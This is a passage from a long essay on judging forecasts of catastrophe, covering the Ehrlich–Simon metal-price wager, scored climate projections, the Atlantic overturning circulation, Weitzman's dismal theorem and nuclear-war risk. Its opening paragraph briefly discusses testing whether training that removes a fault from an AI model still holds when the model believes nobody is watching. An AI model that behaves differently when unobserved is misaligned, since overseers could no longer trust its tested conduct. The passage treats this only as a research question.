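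The same difficulty affects tests of behavior. Researchers could check whether training that removes a fault from one generation of models still works on the next, including when a model has reason to believe that nobody is watching. Barnett and colleagues should expect it to work, perhaps after some adjustment. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such methods to fail only once AI has crossed the gap. Until they say which abilities would show that a model has crossed it, no success can count against their theory, although an early failure would count in its favor.

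## The Ehrlich–Simon wager on metal prices

In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the economist Julian Simon bet on what five metals would cost in ten years. Ehrlich had forecast mass famine, while Simon expected resources to become more plentiful as the population grew. Simon won, and his admirers have cited the result ever since against warnings of environmental disaster. The bet had a fixed date and a clear outcome, and both men had agreed to the terms, but metal prices had little to do with whether people would starve.

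### The terms and the result

Ehrlich became famous with *The Population Bomb*, a 1968 bestseller which argued that population growth was outrunning the food supply. He expected other resources to run short too, which would raise their prices. Simon agreed that population growth could raise prices for a while. But according to HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight*, he thought people would respond by using less, finding new supplies, inventing substitutes and recycling, until prices fell below their level before the shortage.

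In 1969 Ehrlich said he would take even money that England would not exist in the year 2000. Simon offered to accept that bet or a more practical one, staking $10,000 that the cost of raw materials, including grain and oil, would not rise in the long run. Ehrlich could choose the materials and any date more than a year away. Ehrlich accepted with John Harte and John Holdren, two scientists who shared his concerns. In *The Doomslayer*, Ed Regis (1997) quotes him as wanting to accept "before other greedy people jump in". Simon then reduced the stake to $1,000.

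Ehrlich's group picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and bought $200 worth of each on paper at the prices of September 29, 1980. Ten years later, the two sides would value the same quantities at inflation-adjusted prices. If the metals were worth more than $1,000 in total, Simon would pay the difference, and if they were worth less, Ehrlich's group would pay it.

The world's population grew by more than 800 million during the decade, but all five metals became cheaper after inflation, so Simon won. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) shows that tin and tungsten fell by more than 60% and copper by about 20%. Nickel and chromium fell only slightly, and both would have risen if the bet had ended in 1989. In October 1990 Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for $576.07, which implies that the basket had lost 58% of its value. HumanProgress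 puts the fall at 36%, perhaps because it used different price data.

### From famine to the price of tin

Manufacturers need these metals for electronics, cars and buildings, so if Ehrlich was right, more people would mean shortages and higher prices (WNIJ, 2014). This reasoning assumes that demand for metal grows with population and that miners cannot increase supply fast enough to keep up.

Even if both assumptions hold, metal does not have to become expensive before a famine can happen. Ehrlich's forecasts about metal and food shared a premise, that people were using up the planet's resources faster than they could find replacements, but either could come true without the other. Farmers could run out of soil and water while copper stayed cheap. A large enough famine might even make copper cheaper, because fewer people would be buying it. A proxy question, one that people can check soon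 in place of one they cannot, is badly chosen if the disaster itself could produce an answer that counts as evidence against it.

In *Betrayal of Science and Reason* (1996), Paul and Anne Ehrlich write that Paul Ehrlich and his partners said at the time that the metals were not critical indicators, and that soils, forests, groundwater and species diversity mattered more. They took the bet because Simon would otherwise have accused environmental scientists of refusing to back their words with money, and because they thought they had a good chance of winning. But Simon's offer had included grain, so Ehrlich could have bet on the price of food, which was much closer to what he had been predicting.

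Tin shows how many things can move a price. It became much more expensive in the late 1970s, and Malaysian producers tried to corner the market in 1981 and 1982. Meanwhile, miners found rich new deposits in the Brazilian Amazon, and manufacturers began to replace tin with aluminum and plastic in packaging. An international cartel tried to support the price by keeping a quarter of the world's annual production off the market, but it ran out of money. Between October 1985 and March 1986, tin fell from $5.50 to $2.50 a pound.

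Simon's theory predicts developments like Brazil's new mines and the switch to aluminum, so to that extent he won for the reasons he gave. The collapse of a cartel has little to do with either man's theory, and neither does the recession of the early 1980s. The Ehrlichs point out that this recession slowed growth in demand for industrial metals, and they attribute it partly to the doubling of oil prices in 1979. The starting year also helped Simon. Sabin (2013), in *Betting the Future of the Planet*, observes that 1980 came at the end of a decade of mostly rising metal prices, and that Simon might have lost if the bet had started at another time.

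### Running the bet again

Several economists have tested how much the outcome depended on the decade. In *Luck or skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) used inflation-adjusted prices of the same five metals from 1900 to 2008. For each starting year, they calculated what equal dollar amounts of the five metals would be worth ten years later. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 ten-year bets, with an average gain of 12.8%. The decade of the actual bet was among the fifteen worst for him, and 1998 to 2008 was the best. Earlier writers looked only at bets starting at the turn of each decade and found that Simon would have won five out of ten in the twentieth century.

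Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, treated the wager as a financial contract in which Simon had bet against Ehrlich's basket of metals. Simon won in 37% of the price histories they simulated, according to *More evidence that Julian Simon was lucky in the Simon-Ehrlich bet* (2022). They also tried other baskets for the 1980s and found that Ehrlich would still have lost with a broader selection of resources, though he might have lost a few hundred dollars less.

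HumanProgress replaced dollars with hours of work, dividing each metal's price by the hourly pay of American blue-collar workers. Simon then won 54.2% of the bets, or 69.9% excluding years when the United States was at war. HumanProgress justified the exclusion by citing a clause in the contract that canceled the bet if the country was at war in late September 1990.

| Rerun | Ehrlich wins | Simon wins |
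|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues, ten-year bets | 61.6% | 38.4% |
| Kiel and colleagues, 25-year bets | 59.5% | 40.5% |
| Emmett and Grabowski, simulated bets | 63% | 37% |
| HumanProgress, priced in hours of work | 45.8% | 54.2% |
| HumanProgress, the same without war years | 30.1% | 69.9% |

The price of a metal in hours of work depends on wages as well as on the metal's price in dollars. If the price of copper stays the same while wages double, a worker can afford twice as much copper, but copper has not become easier to find. Simon cared about what people could afford, so this measure suits his larger view, but he and Ehrlich had agreed to adjust only for inflation.

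Ehrlich's 61.6% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the 99 periods overlap and a single boom or slump affects many of them. The data contain only about ten separate decades, and winning six out of ten is close to what chance would produce. The basket also gave him a small mathematical advantage. Suppose it holds $200 each of two metals, and over ten years one doubles in price and the other halves. The first holding gains $200 and the second loses only $100, so Ehrlich wins even though prices have no upward trend. This may partly explain why Our World in Data, which treated each metal in each decade since 1900 as a separate bet, found a roughly even split.

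Over the whole period, prices rose and fell but did not change very much overall, although the world now produces about 40 times as much copper a year as in 1900 and 250 times as much nickel. Our World in Data concludes that the long record favors Simon but that the bet was a poor test of the two men's claims, which were about the long run. Both sides have lost other bets on prices. Simon lost one on timber, and in 2010 an economist who had expected oil to get cheaper had to pay a forestry professor. Matthew Simmons, an investment banker, predicted in 2005 that oil would average more than $200 a barrel in 2010, and he lost $5,000 when it averaged $80.

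Simon's win is still evidence that resources are not running out, and it was not pure luck. Suppose that metal prices rise in 60% of decades if resources are not running out, roughly as Kiel and colleagues found, and in 80% if they are. A fall is then twice as likely if Simon is right, which is one bit of evidence. A reader who began with even odds should lower the chance that resources are running out to 33%. If prices had risen, the same reader should have raised it only to 57%. The reruns show that Simon took the side less likely to win, so his win is stronger evidence than a win for Ehrlich would have been. But it is evidence about metals, and a reader who worries about food has to decide how far it applies to food.

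### The bet that Simon refused

In May 1995 Simon wrote in the *San Francisco Chronicle* that every measure of material and environmental welfare had improved, and he challenged environmentalists to bet that any trend in material human welfare would get worse. The Scientist's *Notebook* reported the reply. Ehrlich and Stephen Schneider, a climatologist, offered to bet $1,000 on each of fifteen trends over ten years. Comparing 1994 with 2004, or averages of the years around them, they predicted:

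- a warmer climate, more carbon dioxide and nitrous oxide in the air, more ozone in the lower atmosphere, and higher emissions of sulfur dioxide in Asia;
- less fertile cropland, farm soil, rice and wheat, and ocean fish per person, and less firewood per person in developing countries;
- less virgin tropical forest and fewer plant and animal species;
- more deaths from AIDS, lower sperm counts with more reproductive disorders, and a wider gap in wealth between the richest and poorest tenths of humanity.

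Simon refused because he wanted to bet on direct measures of welfare, such as life expectancy, food intake and death rates. He said it was as if he had offered to bet that athletes would perform better at the next Olympics, and his opponents wanted to bet on the track, the weather or the officials instead.

Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak (2021) worked out the hypothetical results in *Care to Wager Again?*, which Bet On It's *Truth Serum* quotes. Ehrlich and Schneider would have won eleven of the fifteen bets and Simon one, with three too uncertain to call. With more recent data the score was nine to three, partly because deaths from AIDS rose as predicted and then fell sharply. Simon would have won on nearly all of his own measures, losing only on skin cancer. Life expectancy, for example, rose from 66.1 years in 1994 to 68.7 in 2004, and fish consumption per person rose by 7% once farmed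 fish are included.

Many of the fifteen predictions would have come true whether disaster was coming or progress continued, so their likelihood ratio between those two theories is close to 1. Cropland per person falls when population grows faster than farmland, even if each field yields far more. Families that can afford gas or electricity stop collecting firewood. Nobody who followed the subject in 1995 expected carbon dioxide to fall by 2004. Bet On It remarks that anyone can offer terms so lopsided that no sensible opponent would accept them.

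However, the Ehrlichs say they wanted Simon to withdraw his statement that everything was improving. Their list suited that purpose, because one worsening measure is enough to refute a claim that every measure is improving. Simon had written about environmental as well as human welfare, so he was retreating when he declined to bet on the environment.

There is also a more serious argument for the list. Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026), written by a friend after Ehrlich's death in March, reports that he admitted he hadn't known enough economics in 1980 to appreciate how markets drive down commodity prices. He also came to think that the most important things people get from nature, such as a stable climate and fertile soil, are public goods without a market price. A copper shortage raises the price, which leads miners to look for more, but no price rises when a species disappears,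 so Simon's mechanism does not operate. His win on metals is therefore poor evidence about such losses. His preferred measures would eventually reflect them, but perhaps late, because people can live well for a long time while using up something they depend on.

### The famines that did not come

Ehrlich's forecasts about food could be checked directly, without a proxy such as metal prices. He wrote in *The Population Bomb*, as quoted by Cambridge Blog (2017), that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people will starve to death", and later editions moved the date to the 1980s. He was more careful elsewhere in the first edition, in a passage quoted by American Vision, where he attributed the forecast of massive famines by the early 1980s to pessimists but added that most of the evidence was on their side. According to PaperBackSwap, he also thought India could not possibly feed 200 million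 more people by 1980.

Ehrlich had predicted a great increase in deaths, but deaths from famine fell while the population grew. Sabin writes that food production kept pace with population and that life expectancy rose in most of the world. According to Our World in Data figures cited in HumanProgress' *Famines kill far fewer people today than they did in the past*, famines often killed more than 10 million people a decade until the 1960s, but have since killed one or two million a decade. Famine still killed over a million people between 2020 and 2023.

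Ehrlich later conceded that he had overstated his case and underestimated the green revolution, the spread of high-yield crops and the fertilizer and irrigation they needed. He also argued that famine had been less severe partly because birth rates fell, as his book had urged. Warnings can prevent the disasters they describe. Sabin cites damage to the ozone layer, which led governments to phase out the chemicals responsible. But this defense does not fit Ehrlich's 1968 prediction that hundreds of millions would starve "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now".

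Ehrlich's famine forecasts are much better evidence against his argument than the metal prices are. Suppose there was a 90% chance of hundreds of millions of famine deaths by 1990 if his theory was right, which is less confident than he sounded, and a 2% chance if it was wrong. The absence of those deaths is then about ten times as likely if he was wrong. A reader who started with even odds should lower the chance that he was right to 9%, compared with 33% after the bet on metals. They also don't need to assume any connection between metals and food. The wager is still better known, perhaps because a check for $576.07 makes a better story.

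Sabin describes how conservative commentators used Ehrlich's record, and often the bet itself, to dismiss warnings about climate change, including those from people who had made no forecasts like his. Ehrlich's errors are a reason to trust his own later forecasts less, but climate scientists rely on different evidence. Acting on his forecasts would also have harmed people. When a scientific journal's tribute called him a visionary, Demsas (2026) objected in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* that he had wanted the United States to help India sterilize men who already had several children.

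Ehrlich stood by his theory but stopped attaching dates to it. In 2009 he and Anne Ehrlich admitted that the scenarios in *The Population Bomb* had been far off, especially in their timing, yet *The Population Bomb Revisited*, published that year, calls the book's basic message even more important than it had been forty years earlier. In 2011 he said that humans were on course to destroy the systems that keep them alive, and that society would then collapse. The predicted famines did not happen, which refutes a theory that puts the disaster before 1990. Their absence is much weaker evidence against a collapse at some unstated time, but a forecast without a date also can't be refuted by a deadline passing, as the earlier one was.

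## Climate: a good record on warming, and what it says about collapse

Climate scientists have put dates and numbers on their forecasts since about 1970, and enough time has passed to check many of them. Most early projections of average warming were fairly accurate, including some made when the world seemed to be cooling. But some of the worst fears concern abrupt changes that nobody has observed, such as the collapse of a major system of ocean currents, and a model that predicts average temperature well could still be wrong about those changes.

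### How to score a projection

A climate projection combines a physical model with a guess about how much carbon dioxide and other pollution people will emit. The model calculates how much the planet warms when the atmosphere traps more heat. Emissions depend on politics, technology and economic growth. If the world warms less than projected, the model's physics may be wrong, or people may have emitted less than assumed.

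*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) separated the two. It examined 14 projections from early papers and three from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, dating from 1970 to 2001. It compared each projection only with temperatures after its publication, up to 2017 at the latest, because modelers may have adjusted their models to fit earlier temperatures.

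They first compared the projected and observed temperature trends directly. Then they compared the warming per unit of forcing, which is the extra heat that greenhouse gases and other human influences trap, in watts per square meter. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.7 watts per square meter, so they expressed the result as

warming for doubled carbon dioxide = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing).

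If forcing rose by 1 watt per square meter and the temperature by 0.5°C, for example, the result would be 1.85°C. A projection counted as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them included zero. Each projection also received a skill score, where 1 means perfect agreement and a score below 0 means a forecast of no change would have done better.

On temperature alone, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. Four projected too much warming and three too little. On warming per unit of forcing, 14 of the 17 were consistent. The average skill score was 0.69 on both measures.

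Climate modelers can defend the adjustment for forcing against the charge that it excuses their misses. They stated their assumptions about emissions in advance, and researchers can estimate the actual forcing without looking at how well the model did. Yudkowsky had a weaker defense against a similar complaint from Ngo, when he called his 2008 argument about self-improving AI correct but about the wrong subject. The adjustment can also lower a projection's score. One projection from 1970 scored 0.91 on temperature but only 0.41 on warming per unit of forcing. Several models of that decade ignored the heat that the deep ocean absorbs, which made them too sensitive. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low. The two errors roughly canceled, so the models got the temperature right partly by luck.

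The 17 results are weaker evidence than 17 independent successes would be, because some projections came from the same model and all of them concern the same planet. But the projections were risky predictions in Popper's sense, especially those from the 1970s. A forecast of no warming would have seemed at least as reasonable then, and it would have failed.

### Hansen's three scenarios

In 1988 James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, told the United States Senate about a model that he and his colleagues had run with three assumptions about emissions. Scenario A assumed rapid growth, and Scenario C assumed drastic cuts. They called Scenario B "perhaps the most plausible of the three".

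By 2017 Scenario B had overestimated the warming since publication by about 54%, and critics have cited it as a failure. Part of the error came from its forcing, which had grown 27% faster than the real one, mainly because Hansen's team expected more methane and halocarbons (industrial gases, some of which damage the ozone layer). Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 to correct for this leaves the model about 21% too sensitive, which is within the uncertainty of the comparison.

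| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in forcing, compared with observations | 97% faster | 27% faster | roughly flat after 2000 |
| Skill score for temperature | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Skill score for warming per unit of forcing | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.28 |
| Projected warming per decade from 1984 | 0.35°C | 0.29°C | 0.15°C |

The method fails for Scenario C. The oceans take decades to respond to extra heat, so the model's planet kept warming after its forcing had leveled off. Dividing that warming by the small change in forcing made the model look too sensitive. The last row of the table comes from RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, which climate scientists update every year. With data through 2025, the observed trend since 1984 is 0.23°C per decade, between the trends for Scenarios B and C.

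### The heat of 2023 to 2025

The unusual heat of the last few years has complicated the scoring. Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*, which Hausfather wrote in December 2025, examines three later generations of models. Those from around 2004 match the warming since 1970 almost exactly but have been too cool since the early 2000s. Those from around 2020 have, on average, warmed about 23% too fast since 1970 but fit the last two decades well. Which of these two generations looks more accurate therefore depends on the starting year chosen.

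The observed rate of warming over the past 15 years was about 0.4°C per decade, and Hausfather thinks natural variation probably accounts for part of it. El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, raised global temperatures in 2024, and La Niña, its cooler counterpart, lowered them in 2011. He also recalls that warming seemed to slow between 1998 and 2012, and that this apparent slowdown later largely vanished.

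Mann, Steinman and colleagues (2026), in *2024 global temperature record is consistent with model-predicted warming*, combined the warming that models attribute to humans, volcanoes and the sun with simulated natural variation, and found about a 12% chance of a year at least as hot as 2024. Without human influence, none of their 40,000 simulations was that hot, and even with a deliberately exaggerated amount of natural variation, the chance was around 0.08%. The likelihood ratio in favor of human-caused warming is therefore about 150, or more than seven bits of evidence from a single year. The 2024 record is weaker evidence that the models have the amount of warming right, because Mann and colleagues had first scaled the models to fit temperatures up to 2022.

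Others find the heat harder to explain. *State of the climate* (Hausfather 2026) cites an analysis by the research group Berkeley Earth, which put the chance of the 2023–25 temperatures at less than one in 100 if only greenhouse gases and natural variation were at work. A fall in sulfur pollution, which cools the planet by reflecting sunlight, probably also contributed. The temperature in 2025 was almost exactly the average of the latest models. All three years were above the IPCC's central estimate, though generally within its range.

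The IPCC's estimate is lower than the average because it gives less weight to models that reproduce past temperatures badly, including some very sensitive ones. That weighting may have been a mistake. IntelliNews' *The world is on track to warm 25% more* reports that Gyuleva and colleagues found natural variation had held temperatures down between 1981 and 2014, the period earlier researchers used to grade the models. If they are right, some of those models were graded poorly because the period was unusually cool.

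Hansen still makes near-term predictions. In January 2026, Hausfather expected the year to be between the second and fourth warmest on record. In June, Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues (2026) predicted a record in *Yes, 2026 is on Track to be the Hottest Year*. They based this on their view that the climate is more sensitive than most scientists think. A record would support Hansen's theory only slightly, because natural variation can also produce one when sensitivity is moderate.

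### Bets on temperature

In 1989 Hansen bet Hugh Ellsaesser $100 that a new temperature record would come within three years. It came in 1990, and Ellsaesser paid.

The climate scientist James Annan later looked for larger bets. As Annan (2005) tells it, the physicist Richard Lindzen had said that the climate was as likely to cool as to warm over the next 20 years, but would bet on cooling only at odds of 50 to 1. At those odds, the bet would have favored Lindzen if the chance of cooling was just over 2%. Annan's rough calculation from the IPCC's projections put that chance at 10%, half of it from the possibility of a large volcanic eruption. Someone who fully accepted the IPCC's view would therefore have been glad to take Lindzen's side. The odds Lindzen wanted were more informative than the result of a bet would have been, because warming is only 1.8 times as likely on Annan's figures (90%)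 as on an even chance (50%).

Several other skeptics declined to bet. Galina Mashnich and Vladimir Bashkirtsev, two Russian solar physicists who expected cooling, eventually agreed to bet Annan $10,000 on whether 2012–2017 would be warmer than 1998–2003. The starting year favored them because El Niño had made 1998 exceptionally hot, but Annan won. Waldman (2018) reports in *Scientists bet $10K on the climate. Guess who lost* that the two would not pay, and that Bashkirtsev proposed a new bet for $100,000. Annan declined because he doubted that they would ever pay. Two years later, they had still not answered his emails, as RealClimate noted in a 2021 tally of climate bets. RealClimate also pointed out that if people can bet without intending to pay, their willingness to bet no longer shows that they believe what they say.

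Annan also lost a bet on when a new temperature record would be set. One commenter on the tally recalled that Annan would have won with a different temperature dataset.

In 2014, the economists Bryan Caplan and Alex Tabarrok accepted a bet that still has three years to run. They win if the average temperature for 2015–2029 is less than 0.05°C above the average for 2000–2014. Their opponent, Yoram Bauman, gave Caplan odds of 3 to 1 and Tabarrok 5 to 1, so the bet was worth taking if Caplan thought he had at least a 25% chance of winning and Tabarrok at least 17%. According to Stand Up Economist's *2026 update on my global warming traffic light bet* (2026), they can now win only if 2026–2029 averages about 1.24°C cooler than the previous eleven years.

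The scoring rule can matter as much as the forecast. In 2007 the forecasting researcher Scott Armstrong challenged Al Gore to bet on whether a forecast of no change would beat the IPCC's, and Gore declined. Fox News' *Al Gore would have lost global warming bet, academic says* reports that Armstrong's forecast was closer in more of the months from 2008 to 2017. But Armstrong had attributed to the IPCC a warming rate of 0.3°C per decade, when its forecast was nearer 0.2°C. He had also scored each month separately, and natural variation hides much of the trend in a single month. By 2020 the satellite data he had chosen showed warming of more than 0.3°C per decade since 2007.

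People who expected sudden disaster lost bets too. William Connolley, a climate modeler, repeatedly won by betting that Arctic summer sea ice would keep shrinking at a steady rate and not collapse. Once, he, Annan and a partner beat a writer who had expected an almost ice-free Arctic and who also had not paid by 2021. RealClimate observes that the winners mostly relied on simple projections without any dramatic change in how the climate behaves, and a collapse of ocean currents would be such a change.

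### The Atlantic overturning circulation

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, or AMOC, is a system of currents that carries heat from the tropics to the north. Warm, salty water flows north near the surface, cools, becomes denser and sinks, then returns south at depth. Rain and melting ice make the northern water less salty and less dense, so less of it sinks. The current then brings less salt north, which weakens the sinking further. Beyond some threshold, this feedback could shut down most of the circulation. Evidence from the ice ages suggests that large, abrupt changes have happened before, but in a climate unlike today's and before anyone could measure them directly.

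Kalvelage (2026), in *A ‘monster web’ of ocean currents is set to collapse*, describes research voyages to study the currents off Greenland. The headline implies more certainty than the science supports. In 2021 the IPCC expected the Atlantic overturning circulation to weaken this century but had medium confidence that it would not collapse abruptly before 2100. Lohmann (2025), in *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse*, writes that some models suggest an irreversible collapse, but the amount of warming needed is highly uncertain.

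The probability of collapse is also hard to estimate from the models. *Constructing efficient score functions for rare event simulation in high-dimensional ocean-climate models* (2026) mentions an experiment in which the circulation collapsed in two of ten runs that were otherwise alike. That suggests a 20% chance, but with only ten runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 56%. Large climate models take too much computing time to run thousands of times, so researchers are developing methods that spend most of that time on runs that seem to be heading toward collapse. Better methods would give a more precise probability of collapse in the model, but as with the collider calculations that Ord and colleagues criticized, that probability applies to the real ocean only if the model is sound.

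Climate models may make the Atlantic circulation too stable, for two reasons. In many models, the circulation carries fresh water into the Atlantic at its southern end, so a weaker circulation leaves the Atlantic saltier, which helps the circulation recover. Measurements suggest that the real circulation carries fresh water out, in which case weakening would make further weakening more likely. Most of the models that the IPCC uses also leave out much of the meltwater from Greenland. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), a review of the research written with the help of AI, concludes that the risk of collapse is not negligible and that scientists may have underestimated it.

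Some researchers have looked for warning signs in observations instead. As a circulation nears its threshold, the forces that restore it after a random disturbance should weaken. It should then recover more slowly, so its fluctuations should become larger and last longer. Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen looked for this pattern in records of North Atlantic surface temperature, which they used as a stand-in for the circulation. In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023), they estimated that the circulation would collapse around the middle of the century, with a 95% range from 2025 to 2095.

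But the warning signs are weak evidence. Critics say that persistent natural fluctuations, or a change in outside influences on the ocean, can produce the same pattern when no threshold is near. Lohmann also uses a simple model to show that the circulation might collapse in stages, as sinking stops in one region and later in another. Different measurements then give different signals, and it is hard to tell whether a partial or full collapse is coming, or when.

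The absence of a collapse by 2095 also wouldn't prove that the circulation had been safe. The AI-assisted review cites a study in which the collapse came up to 1,300 years after the threshold was crossed. The threshold may not be fixed. A Utrecht University study, described in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor* (2026), suggests that the outcome could depend on how fast the world warms as well as how much.

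As of 2026, researchers have not agreed on a probability of collapse. The review assigns low confidence to any estimate of the timing, and according to the work on rare events, the early-warning studies can't reliably give a probability for a particular period.

### The dismal theorem and its limits

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that the lack of a good probability could matter more than the central forecast. His paper *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) contains what he called the dismal theorem. It concerns fat tails, which are probabilities of extreme outcomes that fall more slowly than exponentially as the outcomes get worse. (Deaths in epidemics may have a fat tail too.)

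Suppose the probability of a given amount of warming falls with its fourth power, so that 20°C is 16 times less likely than 10°C. Suppose also that the harm doubles with each degree, so that 20°C is 1,024 times as bad. Then 20°C contributes 64 times as much to the expected loss as 10°C, and 40°C contributes more than 65,000 times as much as 20°C. The expected loss has no limit, and nearly all of it comes from outcomes that almost certainly won't happen. If the probability followed a bell curve instead, it would eventually fall faster than the harm rises, and the expected loss would be finite.

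Weitzman's main point was that limited data may not remove the fat tail. Even if a bell curve describes the climate, scientists have to estimate its width from finitely many observations, and the true width could always be greater than they think. Allowing for this turns the bell curve into a distribution with a fat tail. More observations make the tail thinner, but the probability still falls only as some power of the warming, and harm that grows exponentially eventually outpaces any power. The harm grows without limit because Weitzman used a standard formula in which each further loss hurts more as people become poorer, with no upper bound as their consumption approaches zero.

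He accepted that some limit on the harm would make the answer finite, and he did not conclude that society should spend everything it has on preventing climate change. But he argued that the answer would depend mostly on that limit, which nobody knows how to set. A cost-benefit analysis that leaves out the tail could therefore be badly misleading, even if it describes moderate warming well.

William Nordhaus, who pioneered such analyses, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). (His 1977 paper, one of the 17 projections that Hausfather and colleagues scored, projected too much warming, but the warming it projected per unit of forcing was consistent with observations.) He agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters but argued that the theorem holds only under special conditions. One is that people would give up unlimited amounts to avoid a tiny chance of ruin.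 In practice they accept small risks of death for modest benefits, and a society that followed the theorem would have to spend almost everything on preventing asteroid impacts. Nordhaus added that if people learned that warming was much worse than expected, governments could cut emissions faster before the worst happened.

The objection about unlimited spending seems right, and it defeats the literal version of the theorem. The hope of learning in time is reasonable for average warming, which scientists can measure every year. It is much less reasonable for the Atlantic circulation, because the warning signs are ambiguous and we could cross the threshold long before the currents stop.

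### What carries over from warming to collapse

The record on warming strongly supports one premise of the argument for collapse, that continued emissions will keep heating the planet. Someone who dismisses the danger because they expect no more warming is relying on a forecast that has already failed. The record is much weaker evidence of how the ocean will respond. Average temperature depends mainly on how much heat the planet gains and loses, while ocean circulation also depends on salt, ice and where water sinks.

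Direct evidence shows that skill at one does not guarantee skill at the other. In *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations* (2025), Simpson, Shaw and colleagues report that models correctly predicted the rise in average temperature, the rapid warming of the Arctic and the increase in atmospheric moisture. But most models predicted that the eastern tropical Pacific would warm faster than the west, and the opposite happened. Only one of 495 simulations had a trend as strong as the average observed one. The models also predicted warming in the Southern Ocean, which cooled slightly. Some older models reproduced the loss of Arctic sea ice only in runs where the whole planet warmed too much, so they got the ice loss right for the wrong reason. Simpson and colleagues caution that failures are easier to publish than successes, and that anyone who checks enough regions will find some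 mismatches by chance.

Suppose a forecast about the Atlantic circulation requires a model to be right about both the planet's heat balance and the ocean. Before any tests, a reader gives the first a 70% chance and the second a 50% chance, and treats them as independent, so the chance that both are right is 35%. If successful temperature projections raise the first figure to 98%, that chance rises to 49%. Further successes on average temperature could not raise it above 50%, because they provide no evidence about the ocean.

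This limit applies equally to a model that shows a collapse and to one that shows a stable circulation. To overcome it, researchers would have to test the ocean part of a model separately. They could check whether the model reproduces the measured flow of salt and fresh water, and whether it predicts changes in the strength of the currents, which instruments have monitored continuously since 2004. If Lohmann is right that a collapse could come in stages, they might also be able to test the model on the first region where the water stops sinking.

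## Nuclear war and nuclear winter

The modern practice of scoring political forecasts grew out of an effort to prevent nuclear war. In 1984 the psychologist Philip Tetlock joined a US National Academy of Sciences committee that studied how research on human behavior could help prevent one. (He also co-edited *Behavior, Society, and Nuclear War* (1989), which covers crises, public opinion and the causes of war among great powers.) The experts he met disagreed about the Soviet Union. Doves thought that President Reagan's military buildup was strengthening the hardliners in Moscow. Hawks thought that the Soviet system could not reform itself and would respond only to pressure. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985 and soon began to relax controls at home and seek arms agreements abroad. Neither group had foreseen this, but both claimed that it proved them right. Hawks said that Reagan's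 pressure had forced the change, while doves said that a failing economy had forced it and that Reagan had probably slowed it down. According to *Intelligence failures and a theory of change for forecasting*, American intelligence agencies also overestimated Gorbachev's hostility, as they had Khrushchev's and Castro's.

Both groups could claim success because nobody had written down what they expected. Tetlock then spent about twenty years asking experts for probabilities on questions with clear outcomes and dates. His 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* covers some 28,000 forecasts by 284 experts. The experts did little better than chance, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends will continue. Those who explained everything with one big idea did worst, especially on long-range questions in their own specialty.

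Writing forecasts down did not stop experts from making excuses. Some who had expected the Communist Party to keep power argued that they had almost been right, because the coup of August 1991 had nearly succeeded. But written forecasts did make it possible to compare forecasters. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. Forecasts of nuclear war are much harder to score, because there has been no nuclear war since 1945.

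### 81 years without a nuclear war

If nuclear war has the same chance p of happening every year, the chance of getting through n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table applies this to the 81 years since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without nuclear war | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% | almost 100% |
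| 3% | 8% | 95% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |

The long peace is strong evidence against a yearly risk of 10%, but it hardly helps to choose among lower figures. A peace this long is about twice as likely if the yearly risk is 0.1% as if it is 1%, so a reader who began with even odds between the two should now give the 1% figure a 32% chance. The choice matters a great deal because, at 1% a year, a nuclear war in the next century is more likely than not. Moving from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 9 to 1 in favor of the lower figure would take about 485 years of peace.

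This arithmetic assumes a constant risk, but the risk was surely higher during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 than in a quiet month of the 1990s. Eighty-one years at 1% give a 44% chance of avoiding nuclear war, but so do eighty safe years and a single crisis with a 56% chance of war. The record therefore limits estimates of the total risk over those years without showing when the risk was high. It is a guide to the coming years only if they resemble the past ones. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* compares the danger to that facing a frequent flyer who has a 1-in-100 chance of a long delay on each flight, and so is much more likely than not to have one over 100 flights. The comparison shows why a small yearly risk deserves attention, but the crises of 1962 are a weaker guide to those of 2030 than an airline's delays this year are to its next flight.

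### Who is left to count the years

The record of years without nuclear war may also make the danger look smaller than it was, because if a war had killed everyone, nobody would be here to record it. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the anthropic shadow in a 2010 paper, which the EA Forum's *Anthropic shadow* lists along with several replies.

Suppose 1,000 planets each have a 50% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone nine times out of ten. About 500 planets escape it, 50 suffer it and survive, and 450 die. Historians who could visit only the 550 living planets would find that 9% had suffered the catastrophe, far below the true rate of 50%. *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022) explains that this supposed bias grows as the chance of surviving the catastrophe falls. Turchin (2022) argues in *A Pin and a Balloon* that if survival has hidden the true danger,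 a sterilizing catastrophe may be long overdue, and a small human action could set it off.

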